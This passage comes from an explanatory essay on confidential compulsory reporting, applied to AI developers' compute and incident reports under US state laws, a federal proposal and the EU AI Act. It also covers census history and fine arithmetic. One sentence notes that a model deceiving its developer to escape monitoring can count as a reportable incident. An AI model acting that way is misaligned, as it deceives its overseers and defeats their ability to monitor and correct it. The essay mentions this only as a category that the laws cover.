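# Anonymous but compulsory reporting: how to design it, and where it fails when a few large firms dominate

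## What an anonymous but compulsory return is

An anonymous but compulsory return is a report that a firm must file with a public body by a fixed date or face a penalty. The firm is promised that nobody outside an agreed group will connect the figures with it. Governments have gathered business statistics on roughly these terms for more than a century. More recently, they have begun to ask firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) how much computing power they hold and what their systems can do. Firms have reason to keep both secret, since a competitor could use the information to plan.

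The reporter is the firm that must file, and the collector is the body that receives the return. An aggregate is a total, average or count that the collector computes from several returns, and it is usually all that the public sees.

### Why the state compels, and why it promises secrecy

The United States Economic Census is an ordinary example. Every five years the Census Bureau asks businesses where they operate, what they do, how many people they employ, what they pay them, and how much they earn from each type of product or service. Answers for 2022 were due on 15 March 2023, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the results are used in the country's figures for gross domestic product and producer prices. The census covered over 8 million establishments, according to the Census Bureau's *2022 Economic Census* (2023). About 4 million of these answered directly,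 and the bureau filled in the rest, mostly small businesses, from records the government already held.

No firm may decline to answer a compulsory return. In the United States, section 224 of the census statute, *Title 13* of the U.S. Code, sets a fine of up to $500 for the responsible person at a business who does not answer, and up to $10,000 for one who wilfully gives a false answer. The Census Bureau reads the section together with a 1984 sentencing law and warns that the fine for not answering can reach $5,000. Compulsion matters most where a few firms are very large. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer 2009), a history that draws on federal archives, describes how the US Bureau of Mines gathered its oil statistics through voluntary forms in the 1950s. The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, warned in 1958 that the statistics would be worthless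 if a single large firm refused to answer.

A fine can make a firm answer, but it does much less to make the answer candid, which is the main reason for promising secrecy. Richard Scammon, then director of the Census Bureau, told a House committee in 1962 that if firms learned that their returns might be used against them, the government would receive "as dubious a set of reports as the imagination of man can devise". Anderson and Seltzer describe a case from the late 1950s in which the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, asked the bureau for the returns of certain companies. Ed Goldfield, a census official, refused and pointed out that the Commission could put its own name on a copy of the census form and compel the same answers. By Goldfield's account, the Commission's staff replied that they wanted the census returns because the companies had filled them in honestly,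 believing that no harm would follow.

The Commission then demanded the duplicates that companies kept in their own files. In December 1961 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the Commission in a case against the St. Regis Paper Company, holding that the census statute restrained only the officials who received the returns. Congress reversed the result within a year by making the duplicates immune from legal process. Goldfield told his story three decades later and from one side of the dispute, but it fits the fact that the Commission went to court for copies of figures it could have demanded afresh. Nobody in this history measured how much more honest the confidential answers were.

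Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, objected in 1962 that secrecy reduced the administration of justice to "blind man's buff" between departments of one government. He was right that a promise of secrecy to a reporter is also a promise to leave some evidence of wrongdoing unused. A statistical office can accept that because it wants only totals. A government that asks AI firms about dangerous capabilities may well want to act on one firm's answer, so it would give up far more by making the same promise.

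### Compute, capabilities and an invented register

The quantities at issue in AI are less familiar than payroll. A model is the program at the core of an AI system, and developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers using a vast body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Developers train models on computing clusters, which are large groups of specialised chips wired together to work on one job. If a chip such as Nvidia's H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws on AI developers. Because chips differ in power, a register of hardware needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a firm's chips, of any make, as the number of H100s with the same computing power.

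A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as break into a computer system or guide a novice through work with a pathogen. It produces scores and a written account, which cannot be added up across firms the way chip counts can.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that national governments keep a central database of the most advanced models. Developers would report training compute, hardware and evaluation results before releasing a model to the public, and would be fined a percentage of their yearly turnover if they failed to comply. They argued that governments otherwise have to rely on whatever developers volunteer. One of their principles is that the register should be "pragmatically confidential and secure". A designer who adopts that principle has to decide who should be kept from seeing the information in the register.

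The register below is invented. It describes no real firms, and its only purpose is to give the arithmetic something to work on.

| Firm | Holding, in thousands of H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,600 | 36% |
| B | 2,400 | 24% |
| C | 1,500 | 15% |
| D | 900 | 9% |
| E | 700 | 7% |
| F | 500 | 5% |
| G | 250 | 2.5% |
| H | 150 | 1.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% |

The total is 10 million H100-equivalents. A and B together hold 60 percent, and G and H together hold 4 percent.

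### Anonymous towards whom

If the government told these eight firms that their returns would be anonymous, it might mean any of three promises.

Anonymity towards the public and competitors means that nobody can work out a single firm's figure from what the collector publishes, though the collector itself may know everything. Section 9 of *Title 13* of the U.S. Code provides this protection by forbidding any publication that would allow a reader to identify a particular establishment's data.

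Anonymity towards most of the collector's staff means that only a few of them can see which firm reported what. The census statute partly achieves this by letting only sworn officers and employees see individual returns, but that is still a large group. A stricter scheme would name the five or ten people who may see the returns.

Anonymity towards the collector, the strongest promise, means that nobody in the office can tell which firm sent which return. The Economic Census does not offer this. The bureau knows which firms have filed, follows up with those that have not, and assigns account managers to help large companies with their forms. A firm that takes "anonymous" to mean the strongest promise will feel cheated when it learns that it is protected only against publication.

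Section 9 also allows officials to use a return only for statistical purposes. Staff can still see which firm filed it, but a firm that mainly fears prosecution may value this limit on use more than any of the promises about identity.

### Sealed and unlinked returns

Two kinds of return correspond to these promises. With a sealed return, the collector knows who filed it, but the contents stay closed, or open only to named people or under stated conditions, such as a court order. The collector can see that A filed, and when, but cannot see the 3,600 unless someone with the right to open the return does so. A sealed return therefore keeps the promise with respect to the public and most of the staff, as long as the rules on opening hold. It does not make A anonymous to the collector, who can see A's name.

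The rules on who may see a return can change after the firm has filed it. In March 1942 Congress allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give any return the department held, or later received, to any agency that requested it for the conduct of the war. Anderson and Seltzer found at least 31 requests in roughly the first three months after the president issued the rules for making them. In 1944 one agency asked for individual plants' chemical production from the 1939 manufacturing census, which firms had completed under the older, stricter promise of confidentiality. The wartime power lapsed in 1947, after the department had already passed figures to other agencies.

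An unlinked return is one that the collector can read but cannot tie to the firm that filed it. Computer scientists call this property sender anonymity, which *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems* (2022) defines as no one being able to link a particular message to any sender, or any sender to a particular message. The survey largely follows the vocabulary of Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*. It also describes a stronger property, unobservability, which hides the pattern of communication altogether. A compulsory scheme cannot go that far, because the collector needs to see that each firm has sent something. Similarly, a polling clerk ticks off each voter's name, but the ballot goes into the box with nothing on it to identify the voter.

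An unlinked return is meant to keep the filer anonymous to the collector, which a sealed return cannot do. Whether it works depends on the figures. Anyone who knows that A is the largest firm can tell that a nameless return of 3,600 is A's, whereas returns of 250 and 150 might go unrecognised. Unlinking alone does not keep firms anonymous to the public either. If the collector published the eight nameless figures as a list, B would recognise its own 2,400 and could easily tell that the 3,600 was A's.

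### A fine needs a name

The main difficulty with this arrangement is that if returns are anonymous to the collector, the collector doesn't know whom to fine. Both fines in section 224, one for staying silent and one for lying, depend on that knowledge.

Suppose that the eight firms owe unlinked returns and only seven arrive. The collector knows that a firm has broken the law, but not which one. If it keeps a separate list of who has filed, as the polling clerk does, it can again punish firms that don't file. False figures are harder to trace to a firm. Say that C reports 1,000 instead of 1,500, so the total falls to 9,500. A collector that knows from the chip makers' sales that the total should be near 10,000 can tell that at least one of the eight returns is false, but it doesn't know which firm to summon.

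Sealed returns preserve the respondent's name, but someone must open C's envelope to discover the lie, and C's return is then no longer secret from that person. The U.S. census statute similarly limits its protection so that the duty to report truthfully can be enforced. Section 8, which covers copies and special tabulations supplied by the bureau, bars their use to a respondent's detriment "except in the prosecution of alleged violations of this title".

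Penalties are much easier to combine with the weaker promises of anonymity. A collector that knows who filed each return can check it, demand a correction and fine the firm without publishing any figures, though some may become public if the firm contests the fine in open court. So a designer who wants both strict enforcement and anonymity has the most room to hide firms' identities in what is published, and the least to hide them from the collector.

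### Who might be looking

How strong the protection must be depends on who is trying to defeat it. In official statistics, a snooper is anyone who tries to work out one reporter's figure.

A rival can learn more from a published total than other readers can, because it can subtract its own figure. *An Overview of Disclosure Principles*, a Census Bureau paper (Sullivan 1992), gives the example of a state with two fruit stores. If their combined sales are published, each owner can compute the other's exactly. Including more firms does not always help. In another of the paper's examples, a published total of 18,177 consists of 17,000 from one firm, 1,000 from a second and 177 from all the others. The second firm can subtract its own 1,000 and learn that the largest sold at most 17,177, which is about 1 percent above the true figure. In the invented register, a combined figure of 6,000 for A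 and B would reveal each one's holding to the other.

An outsider has filed no return, but can compare the published figures with what lies in the open, such as company accounts, planning applications and announcements of new data centres. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), warned that modern computing and AI make it easier to re-identify people from published data. It was objecting to a Commerce Department order of June 2026 that leaves the Census Bureau only two defences, coarser figures or none. (The department's case, in Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), was that indiscriminate random noise had undermined confidence in its statistics.)

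An insider works at the collector or has power over it. In 1957 the Attorney General asked for the Bureau of Mines' petroleum files during an antitrust investigation. Oil companies could tick a box on the bureau's forms to refuse disclosure, and the bureau had promised to show those companies' data only to defence agencies. Ankeny protested, and his department refused the request at first but then gave in. Officials at the Bureau of the Budget, who oversaw federal statistics, disapproved but decided to keep quiet. One of them wrote in a memorandum, which Anderson and Seltzer reprint, "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". A reporting firm may therefore never learn that the collector has broken its promise. Congress gave all federal statistical agencies a general confidentiality law in 2002, though the two historians doubted that officials could withstand another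 sustained assault.

A foreign state can use all the other snoopers' methods, and it can also plant or bribe an employee or break into the collector's computers. In NPR's *How DOGE's push to amass data could hurt the reliability of future U.S. statistics* (2025), critics of the Trump administration's handling of federal data warn of such break-ins. A register of eight firms' holdings is a better target than any one firm's files. An oath of secrecy is useless against a foreign state, which never swore it. Encryption helps if the thief cannot also steal the key. Leaving the names off protects G and H more than it protects A.

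## Who must report, what, by when and at what penalty

A legislature has to decide which firms must report, what they must report, by when, and what happens if they don't, before anyone can promise to keep the reports secret. Governments have drafted at least five such reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI. The drafts share much of their wording, so their differences are a fair guide to the choices that matter.

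One of the five never took effect. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies training very large models or acquiring very large computing clusters notify it every quarter. The proposal carried out President Biden's October 2023 executive order. It was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to collect reports, but not the department's power to request them, which came from the Defense Production Act of 1950. A later president could therefore revive the scheme without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

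The other four are law. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to register from the same day. The European Union's AI Act contains a short notification duty for general-purpose models.

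| Regime | Who files | What they file | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal (never final) | US persons training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second | Notice of current and planned activities, then answers on security, ownership of models and tests for dangerous capabilities | Quarterly notice; answers within 30 days | No figure in the proposal; the Defense Production Act allows $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful failure | Confidential unless the president finds that secrecy harms national defence |
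| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Serious incidents; large developers also summarise their assessments of risk from models in internal use | 15 days for incidents; every three months for summaries | $1 million per violation | Exempt from the public-records law |
| New York, RAISE Act | As California | As California, plus a registration statement from large developers | 72 hours for incidents; every three months for summaries; registration by 1 January 2027, then every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for not registering | Exempt from the public-records law; the list of registered firms is public |
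| Illinois, SB 315 | As California | As New York | As New York, but yearly registration | As New York | As New York |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notice that a model meets the threshold, with supporting evidence | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Officials owe confidentiality; the list of notified models is public |

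### Purpose and quantity

The Commerce Department had to tie its proposal to national defence, because the Defense Production Act exists to keep American industry ready to supply the armed forces. The department said it needed to know how many companies were building very powerful models or had the hardware to do so, how reliable the models were, how well their owners guarded them against attack, and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon or find flaws in software. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said more loosely in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology".

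These purposes call for different kinds of return. A government can count the firms that hold large clusters from unlinked returns, but to stop the theft of a particular model it has to know whose model it is. The department used one form for both purposes, so every answer would have been tied to a firm's name, even where the name wasn't needed. A designer who separates the purposes at the start can keep the named part of the return short.

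Once the purpose is settled, the drafter has to specify what firms must report. The executive order did this for hardware, requiring companies to report the existence and location of each large cluster and its total computing power. The proposed rule was vaguer. It listed topics the department could ask about: training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers inside a trained model), the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and "other information" bearing on safety or national security. The list did not mention computing power per cluster, but it was open-ended, so the department could still have asked for it. An open-ended list is convenient for the collector, but a firm that does not know what it will be asked next cannot judge what it risks by filing.

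None of the three state laws requires a firm to report how many chips it owns or how much computing power it used. The RAISE Act requires a registration statement with the developer's names, its offices, its major owners and three people to contact. Illinois requires an almost identical statement. The states also receive incident reports and, from large developers, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided that it materially raises catastrophic risk. These are all written accounts, so a state official who had every return still could not fill in the second column of the invented register.

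Registration does reveal something about computing power, because New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. Any firm on either list has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the contents of the later returns are secret.

### Units and thresholds

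A reporting threshold needs a clear definition of the unit it counts. The Commerce proposal counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry usually does. Without that definition, a developer could have counted the pair as one and reported a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 0.9 × 10^26, below the threshold.

The proposal defines clusters less precisely. A cluster counts if its theoretical maximum exceeds 10^20 operations a second "for AI training", but the text does not fix the numerical precision at which a firm should measure that maximum. Nvidia rates an H100 at roughly 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, and developers train with both. The same threshold could therefore mean 100,000 H100s or 50,000, depending on which rating a firm used. A register in H100-equivalents needs a published conversion table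 for the same reason.

The law must also specify which computation counts toward the threshold. California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change to the model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on later training. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 covers the model. The Commerce proposal refers to a single "training run" above 10^26 operations and defines a run as any process by which a model learns from data. Read literally, the proposal would let the developer treat the two stages as separate runs, both below the threshold.

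Counting by cluster raises the same difficulty, because the result depends on where the machines are. Under the proposal, machines belong to one cluster if a network faster than 300 gigabits a second links them. Firm H in the invented register holds 150,000 H100-equivalents. If they are all in one building, H is over the limit on the 16-bit reading. If H divides them equally between two sites with a slower link, neither site reaches 100,000 and H does not have to report its hardware. A government that wants to know national capacity should set its threshold on a firm's total holdings. Counting by cluster is easier to justify if the concern is a single enormous training run.

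Very few companies have to report when thresholds are this high. The Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its limits at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected reporting to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The estimate is two years old, and the department expected the number of companies to grow. But it also planned to raise the thresholds as technology advanced, which would hold the number down.

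Lowering the threshold would put more firms under a legal duty to report, but it would do little to make the largest harder to pick out. If ten firms with 10,000 H100-equivalents each joined the invented register, the number of reporters would rise from 8 to 18, but the total would rise only from 10 million to 10.1 million. A's share would fall from 36 percent to 35.6 percent, leaving it about as exposed as before.

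### Compute as a proxy for risk

Critics of these thresholds commonly object that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods let a later developer match an older model's abilities with fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. The executive order set a limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, so its drafters did not think that equal computing power meant equal risk. California's legislature also acknowledged the problem in its findings for SB 53, warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

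Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is meant to decide who files, and that it does this better than the alternatives. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power does well on all three criteria. Developers budget for it in advance, and buying and running 100,000 chips produces invoices and electricity bills that outsiders can check. Dangerous capability does badly, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. If the duty to file depended on test results, a firm that tested less would also be less likely to have to file.

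The reply holds for choosing who must report, but it doesn't justify a return that contains only a compute figure. A government can infer very little about what a model can do from the fact that it took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The EU's drafters sought a compromise in which a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, but its provider may argue that it does not, and the European Commission may designate models below the line. This is more accurate than a threshold alone, but it leads to an argument over each borderline model in which the firm has to reveal more about it.

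The revenue test is harder to defend as a measure of danger, and it also limits who can be fined. All three states require every frontier developer to report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. Yet the clauses that set the fines apply only to a "large frontier developer" in the New York and Illinois acts and in California's penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). A young laboratory with billions in investment and $400 million in revenue must report an incident within 15 days in California or 72 hours in the other two states, but these clauses set no fine if it fails to do so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the choices that California still has to make. The missing fine is a good reason to review the penalty clause at the same time.

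### Deadlines, nil returns and amendments

Under the Commerce proposal, notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, each covering activities planned for the following six months. The department would then send questions, which the firm had 30 days to answer. The firm had 14 days to resubmit a filing after being told it was incomplete, and 7 days to answer any request for clarification. If the department replied to each document on the day it arrived, a firm that filed on 15 April and needed all three steps would finish by 5 June, about six weeks before the next notice was due. If the department took two weeks over each step, it and the firm would still be dealing with the April notice when the July one was due.

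The state laws require some reports at fixed intervals and others within a set time after an event. For serious incidents, the states differ on which event starts the clock. California allows 15 days from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A reasonable belief usually comes first, sometimes by weeks, so a developer that investigates slowly can argue that the 72 hours run from its later determination. The Illinois act keeps only the reasonable-belief trigger. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

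Deadlines also affect anonymity. If eight firms file on 15 April, nobody can tell from the date on an envelope which firm sent it. But an incident report that arrives three days after a widely reported failure at one company can easily be traced to that company. The quarterly summaries could have avoided this problem, but the states let developers propose a different schedule. New York's office and the Illinois agency have to agree to it, whereas California requires only that it be reasonable and that the developer put it in writing. Once each firm files on its own schedule, a clerk can tell the firms apart by their filing dates. A scheme that relies on unlinked returns needs a common date, and officials should refuse requests to move it.

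A nil return is a statement that the firm has nothing to report. Without one, a regulator cannot tell whether a silent firm did nothing that quarter or broke the law. The Commerce proposal would have required a nil return in each of the seven quarters after a firm's last notice of activity, after which the firm could stop until it had something new to report. If firms file every quarter whether or not they are training a model, the act of filing also no longer reveals to outsiders that a run is planned. The proposal would have given only limited protection, however, because a firm that had never crossed the threshold owed nothing, so its first filing would still have revealed its plans. A designer who wants more protection can require nil returns from every firm above some revenue, though this would be a small nuisance to firms that will never train a large model.

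The three state laws do not require firms to report that they had no incidents. An official who receives no reports in a quarter therefore cannot tell whether there were no incidents or firms failed to report them. The duty to send summaries has a similar gap, because it covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A firm that made no assessment that quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise, although its own published safety framework may commit it to making one. Adding one sentence to require a signed statement that there was no incident or no assessment would close both gaps and let the state prosecute a firm whose statement was false.

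Firms also need a safe way to correct themselves. All three states let a developer amend an incident report as it learns more, and they excuse false statements about catastrophic risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. New York and Illinois require a new registration statement whenever the old one becomes materially out of date, and they fine a firm for each day it leaves false information uncorrected. That seems the right balance, because a firm that finds an error gains by fixing it quickly. But the collector must be able to match the correction to the original return, which is harder when returns don't carry names.

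### What a fine is worth

A firm that thinks only of money will compare what it loses by filing with what it can expect to lose by staying silent. Let *C* be the cost of disclosure, such as the advantage a rival would gain from a leak. Let *F* be the fine, *L* the damage to the firm's reputation if the collector exposes it, and *p* the chance that this happens. The firm files if

*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *C*.

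Suppose a firm expects disclosure to cost it $5 million and puts its chance of exposure at one in two. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of $500,000, a tenth of the cost of disclosure. The firm will file only if exposure would also do more than $9 million of damage to its reputation. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the damage has to exceed $49 million. The figures are invented, and a real firm would struggle to estimate any of them, but the inequality shows which terms a legislator can change.

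The obvious one is the fine, and legislators have been reducing it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. California's SB 53 also had its fine reduced from $10 million during its passage, according to a State Assembly analysis, and the final figure is $1 million per violation. In the example above, the old $10 million fine would have made the firm exactly indifferent at even odds of exposure. With a $1 million fine, damage to the firm's reputation would have to make up the other $9 million.

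The size of the firm matters as much as the size of the fine.

| Type of fine | Firm with revenue of $500 million | Firm with revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One-off, $1 million | 0.2% of revenue, or 17.5 hours of sales | 0.002% of revenue, or 10.5 minutes of sales |
| Daily, $1,000 for a full year | $365,000, or 0.07% | $365,000, or 0.0007% |
| 3% of turnover | $15 million | $1.5 billion |

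A fine would have to be $100 million to weigh as heavily on the larger firm as $1 million does on the smaller one. Repeated fines help a little. Suppose a large developer sends no quarterly summaries to any of the three states for a year, and the courts treat each missing summary as a separate violation and impose the maximum fine every time. California could collect $4 million, and New York and Illinois $10 million each. The total of $24 million would be 4.8 percent of the smaller firm's revenue, enough to hurt it, but only about 0.05 percent of the larger firm's.

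A one-off fine has another weakness. Once the deadline has passed, the firm owes the same amount whether it files the next day or never, so it has no reason to hurry unless the amount depends on the delay. A daily fine grows until the firm files. New York and Illinois chose one for registration, but at $1,000 a day a firm can file a whole quarter late for about $91,000, and would need almost three years to run up $1 million. Turnover-based fines scale with the firm, as McKernon and colleagues wanted for their model registry, and the EU's floor of €15 million stops a firm with little revenue from getting away with a small fine. (The floor and the percentage give the same fine at a turnover of €500 million.) But a conglomerate with a small AI division faces a fine based on everything else it sells, and a court may hesitate to impose that for a late form.

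A drafter could combine a daily fine with one scaled to revenue. At 0.01 percent of annual revenue per day, a firm with revenue of $500 million would owe $50,000 a day and a firm with $50 billion would owe $5 million. Few firms would let that run for a week, and one that had failed to report only because it was disorganised could stop the fine by filing. The three states already need each group's revenue to decide whether a developer is "large", so calculating the fine would require no new information.

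New York and Illinois also bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration. If a court enforced that ban against a company whose product was widely used on Wall Street, the $1,000 a day would matter little by comparison. It is unclear whether New York intends to enforce the ban. When the state opened its registration portal, a spokesperson declined to explain how it would act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers (2026), a trade publication. DIGIT, the new office that runs the scheme, has not yet had to deal with such a case.

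Legislators can also raise *p* or lower *C*. California raises *p* slightly by letting members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Lowering *C* is more promising, because a promise of secrecy can reduce it. Suppose that a leak would cost the firm $5 million but that, having read the confidentiality clause, the firm puts the chance of a leak at one in twenty. Its expected cost of disclosure falls to $250,000, and a $1 million fine with even odds of exposure is enough to make reporting worthwhile, even without reputational damage from being caught. Secrecy can therefore substitute for a larger fine, but only as long as firms believe their reports will stay confidential.

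### What happens when firms may refuse

Evidence on whether compulsion works comes mostly from households. In 2003, at Congress's request, the Census Bureau tested a voluntary version of the American Community Survey, a large compulsory survey of living conditions. The share of households that answered by post fell by more than 20 percentage points. Interviewers recovered most of the loss by telephone and in person, so the final response rate fell by about 4 points. The bureau still estimated that keeping the results as reliable as before would cost at least $59 million more a year. Because the bureau hardly ever prosecutes a household for refusing, most of the difference must have come from telling people that the law required an answer.

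In 2011 Canada's government replaced the compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey. Statistics Canada sent the survey to about one household in three, instead of one in five, to offset the refusals it expected. The response rate was 68.6 percent, down from 93.5 percent for the compulsory form in 2006, and the agency withheld results for roughly a quarter of municipalities, largely because too few of their residents had answered. The larger sample could not correct for the refusals, because people who decline to answer differ from those who reply. The government made the long form compulsory again for 2016, and the response rate rose to 97.8 percent.

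American livestock price reporting is the case closest to a register of large firms. A 1999 law required large meatpackers to report the prices they paid for animals to the Department of Agriculture. Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2005, and the department asked packers to keep reporting voluntarily. Most did, and the department could still publish most of its price reports. Congress renewed the law in October 2006, but the new regulations took effect only in July 2008. This episode is weaker evidence for compulsion than the Canadian census. But it is also weak evidence against compulsion, because the packers had already built their reporting systems and had good reason to expect the duty to return, advantages that a new voluntary scheme would lack.

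When a few firms dominate, the response rate is a misleading guide to how much a register covers. If A alone refuses in the invented register, the response rate is 87.5 percent, because seven of the eight firms have answered, but the returns cover only 64 percent of the computing power. If G and H refuse instead, the response rate is 75 percent and the returns cover 96 percent. A voluntary register would depend on the consent of A and B, who have the most to hide. California's legislature gave a milder version of this problem as a reason for SB 53: the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

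### What else the government may do with the return

Unlike section 9 of the census statute, none of the three states' AI laws limits the purposes for which the state may use the information it receives, which makes them much weaker on this point. All three states do exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, or at least mean to, and they restrict access to the summaries. In California and Illinois, only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the summaries.

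The state laws provide for passing the reports on. California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after giving strong consideration to trade secrets and security. New York's office may share incident reports and summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who sues for the fines. In Illinois the developer sends its incident report directly to the attorney general. A developer that reports candidly may therefore be supplying evidence for a case against itself. Legislators may want that where lives are at stake, but they should then expect reports carefully worded by lawyers, for the reason Richard Scammon gave Congress in 1962.

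The Commerce proposal offered more secrecy under the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish or disclose the returns unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. No court or independent statistician has to agree. This gives firms strong protection from competitors but rather less from the White House.

Small drafting errors can also weaken a promise of secrecy. The RAISE Act's exemption from the public-records law covers reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. New York probably made the error by copying California's exemption after moving the duty to a different section. Another clause protects any report that the office forwards to another government body, and a judge would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. Still, a firm deciding how frank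 to be will notice that the exemption for its most sensitive filing cites the wrong section.

Because state laws overlap, a company that operates nationwide could soon have to file four reports on one serious incident, one in California, one in New York and two in Illinois, not counting any copies forwarded later. Each state may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if the federal government ever adopts one. New York would still require a copy of the federal report at the same time, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if that rule also required independent audits.

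## Collecting returns without linking them to their filers

To collect returns without linking them to their filers, a collector needs a list of the firms that have filed and a set of returns without names, and it must be unable to match the two. At least five methods achieve this or come close. They differ in whom the firm has to trust, what they cost, and which fines the collector can still impose.

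### A separate office that keeps the names

The simplest method is to give every firm a code number, which it writes on its return instead of its name. The firm sends the return to the statistical office, while another body, such as a court registry, holds the identity key, the list that matches codes to firms. After the deadline, the statistical office tells the registry which codes have arrived. If a firm's code is missing, the registry reports that firm for a fine. This method enforces filing without showing names to the statistical office or figures to the registry.

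The firms have to trust the two offices not to compare records, under this government or a later one. A law like the one Congress passed in 1942 could order the offices to do so. The method costs little more than a second office and a list linking returns to firms. Staff can send questions back to a firm through the registry, and a judge can order the registry to name the filer of a false return. But both depend on the list, and the firm is anonymous only while the list stays secret.

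American aviation has used a variant since 1975 in which the filer normally keeps the only record linking them to their report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, wanted them to report hazards and their own mistakes. It decided they would report more freely to NASA, the space agency, which does not punish them. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each report has a strip with the filer's name on it, which NASA's staff can use to contact the filer with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, send it back as a receipt and keep no copy, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

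The pilot can use the strip to avoid a penalty. If the FAA later learns of a violation from another source, it imposes no fine or suspension on a pilot who can prove that he reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot must have had a clean record for the previous five years. The pilots' association AOPA advises members to keep the strip, because nothing else connects them to the report. The FAA says that confidentiality has never been breached in more than four decades under NASA's management, though it has an interest in saying so.

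The scheme is voluntary, and a firm that files a compulsory return gets no such reward. A compulsory register could still copy the scheme's timing. The registry could keep the key that links names to figures for a month, while staff check the figures and send questions, and then destroy it. After that, neither a court nor a later government could match the names to the figures.

### Two envelopes, or an envelope and a postcard

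Postal voting achieves the same separation with two envelopes. In Pennsylvania, for example, a voter seals the ballot in a plain secrecy envelope, puts that inside an outer envelope, and signs the outer one. Officials check the signed envelope and mark the voter's name on their list. They then separate the two envelopes, mix the plain ones and open them. A collector could process returns from eight firms this way in an afternoon, at almost no cost.

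The firms have to trust the staff not to open both envelopes together. Election offices deal with this by letting political parties send observers, and a collector could invite one from each firm to check that its return stays anonymous.

Researchers who run anonymous postal surveys sometimes use a postcard instead of two envelopes. Respondents return a questionnaire with no name on it and separately post a card with their name on it to confirm that they have answered. The researchers stop sending reminders to anyone whose card arrives. Nobody handles a name and an answer together, so respondents don't need to trust the staff as much.

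But a postcard is weaker proof, since a firm can post the card and throw away the form. If eight cards and seven returns arrive, the collector knows that one firm lied but not which. This hardly matters in a survey, where a non-respondent faces at most another reminder, but it matters a good deal if the law sets a fine of $1 million. With two envelopes, a firm has to put something inside to be marked as having filed, although it could seal up a blank sheet and nobody would know whose it was.

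### Tokens that the collector signs without reading

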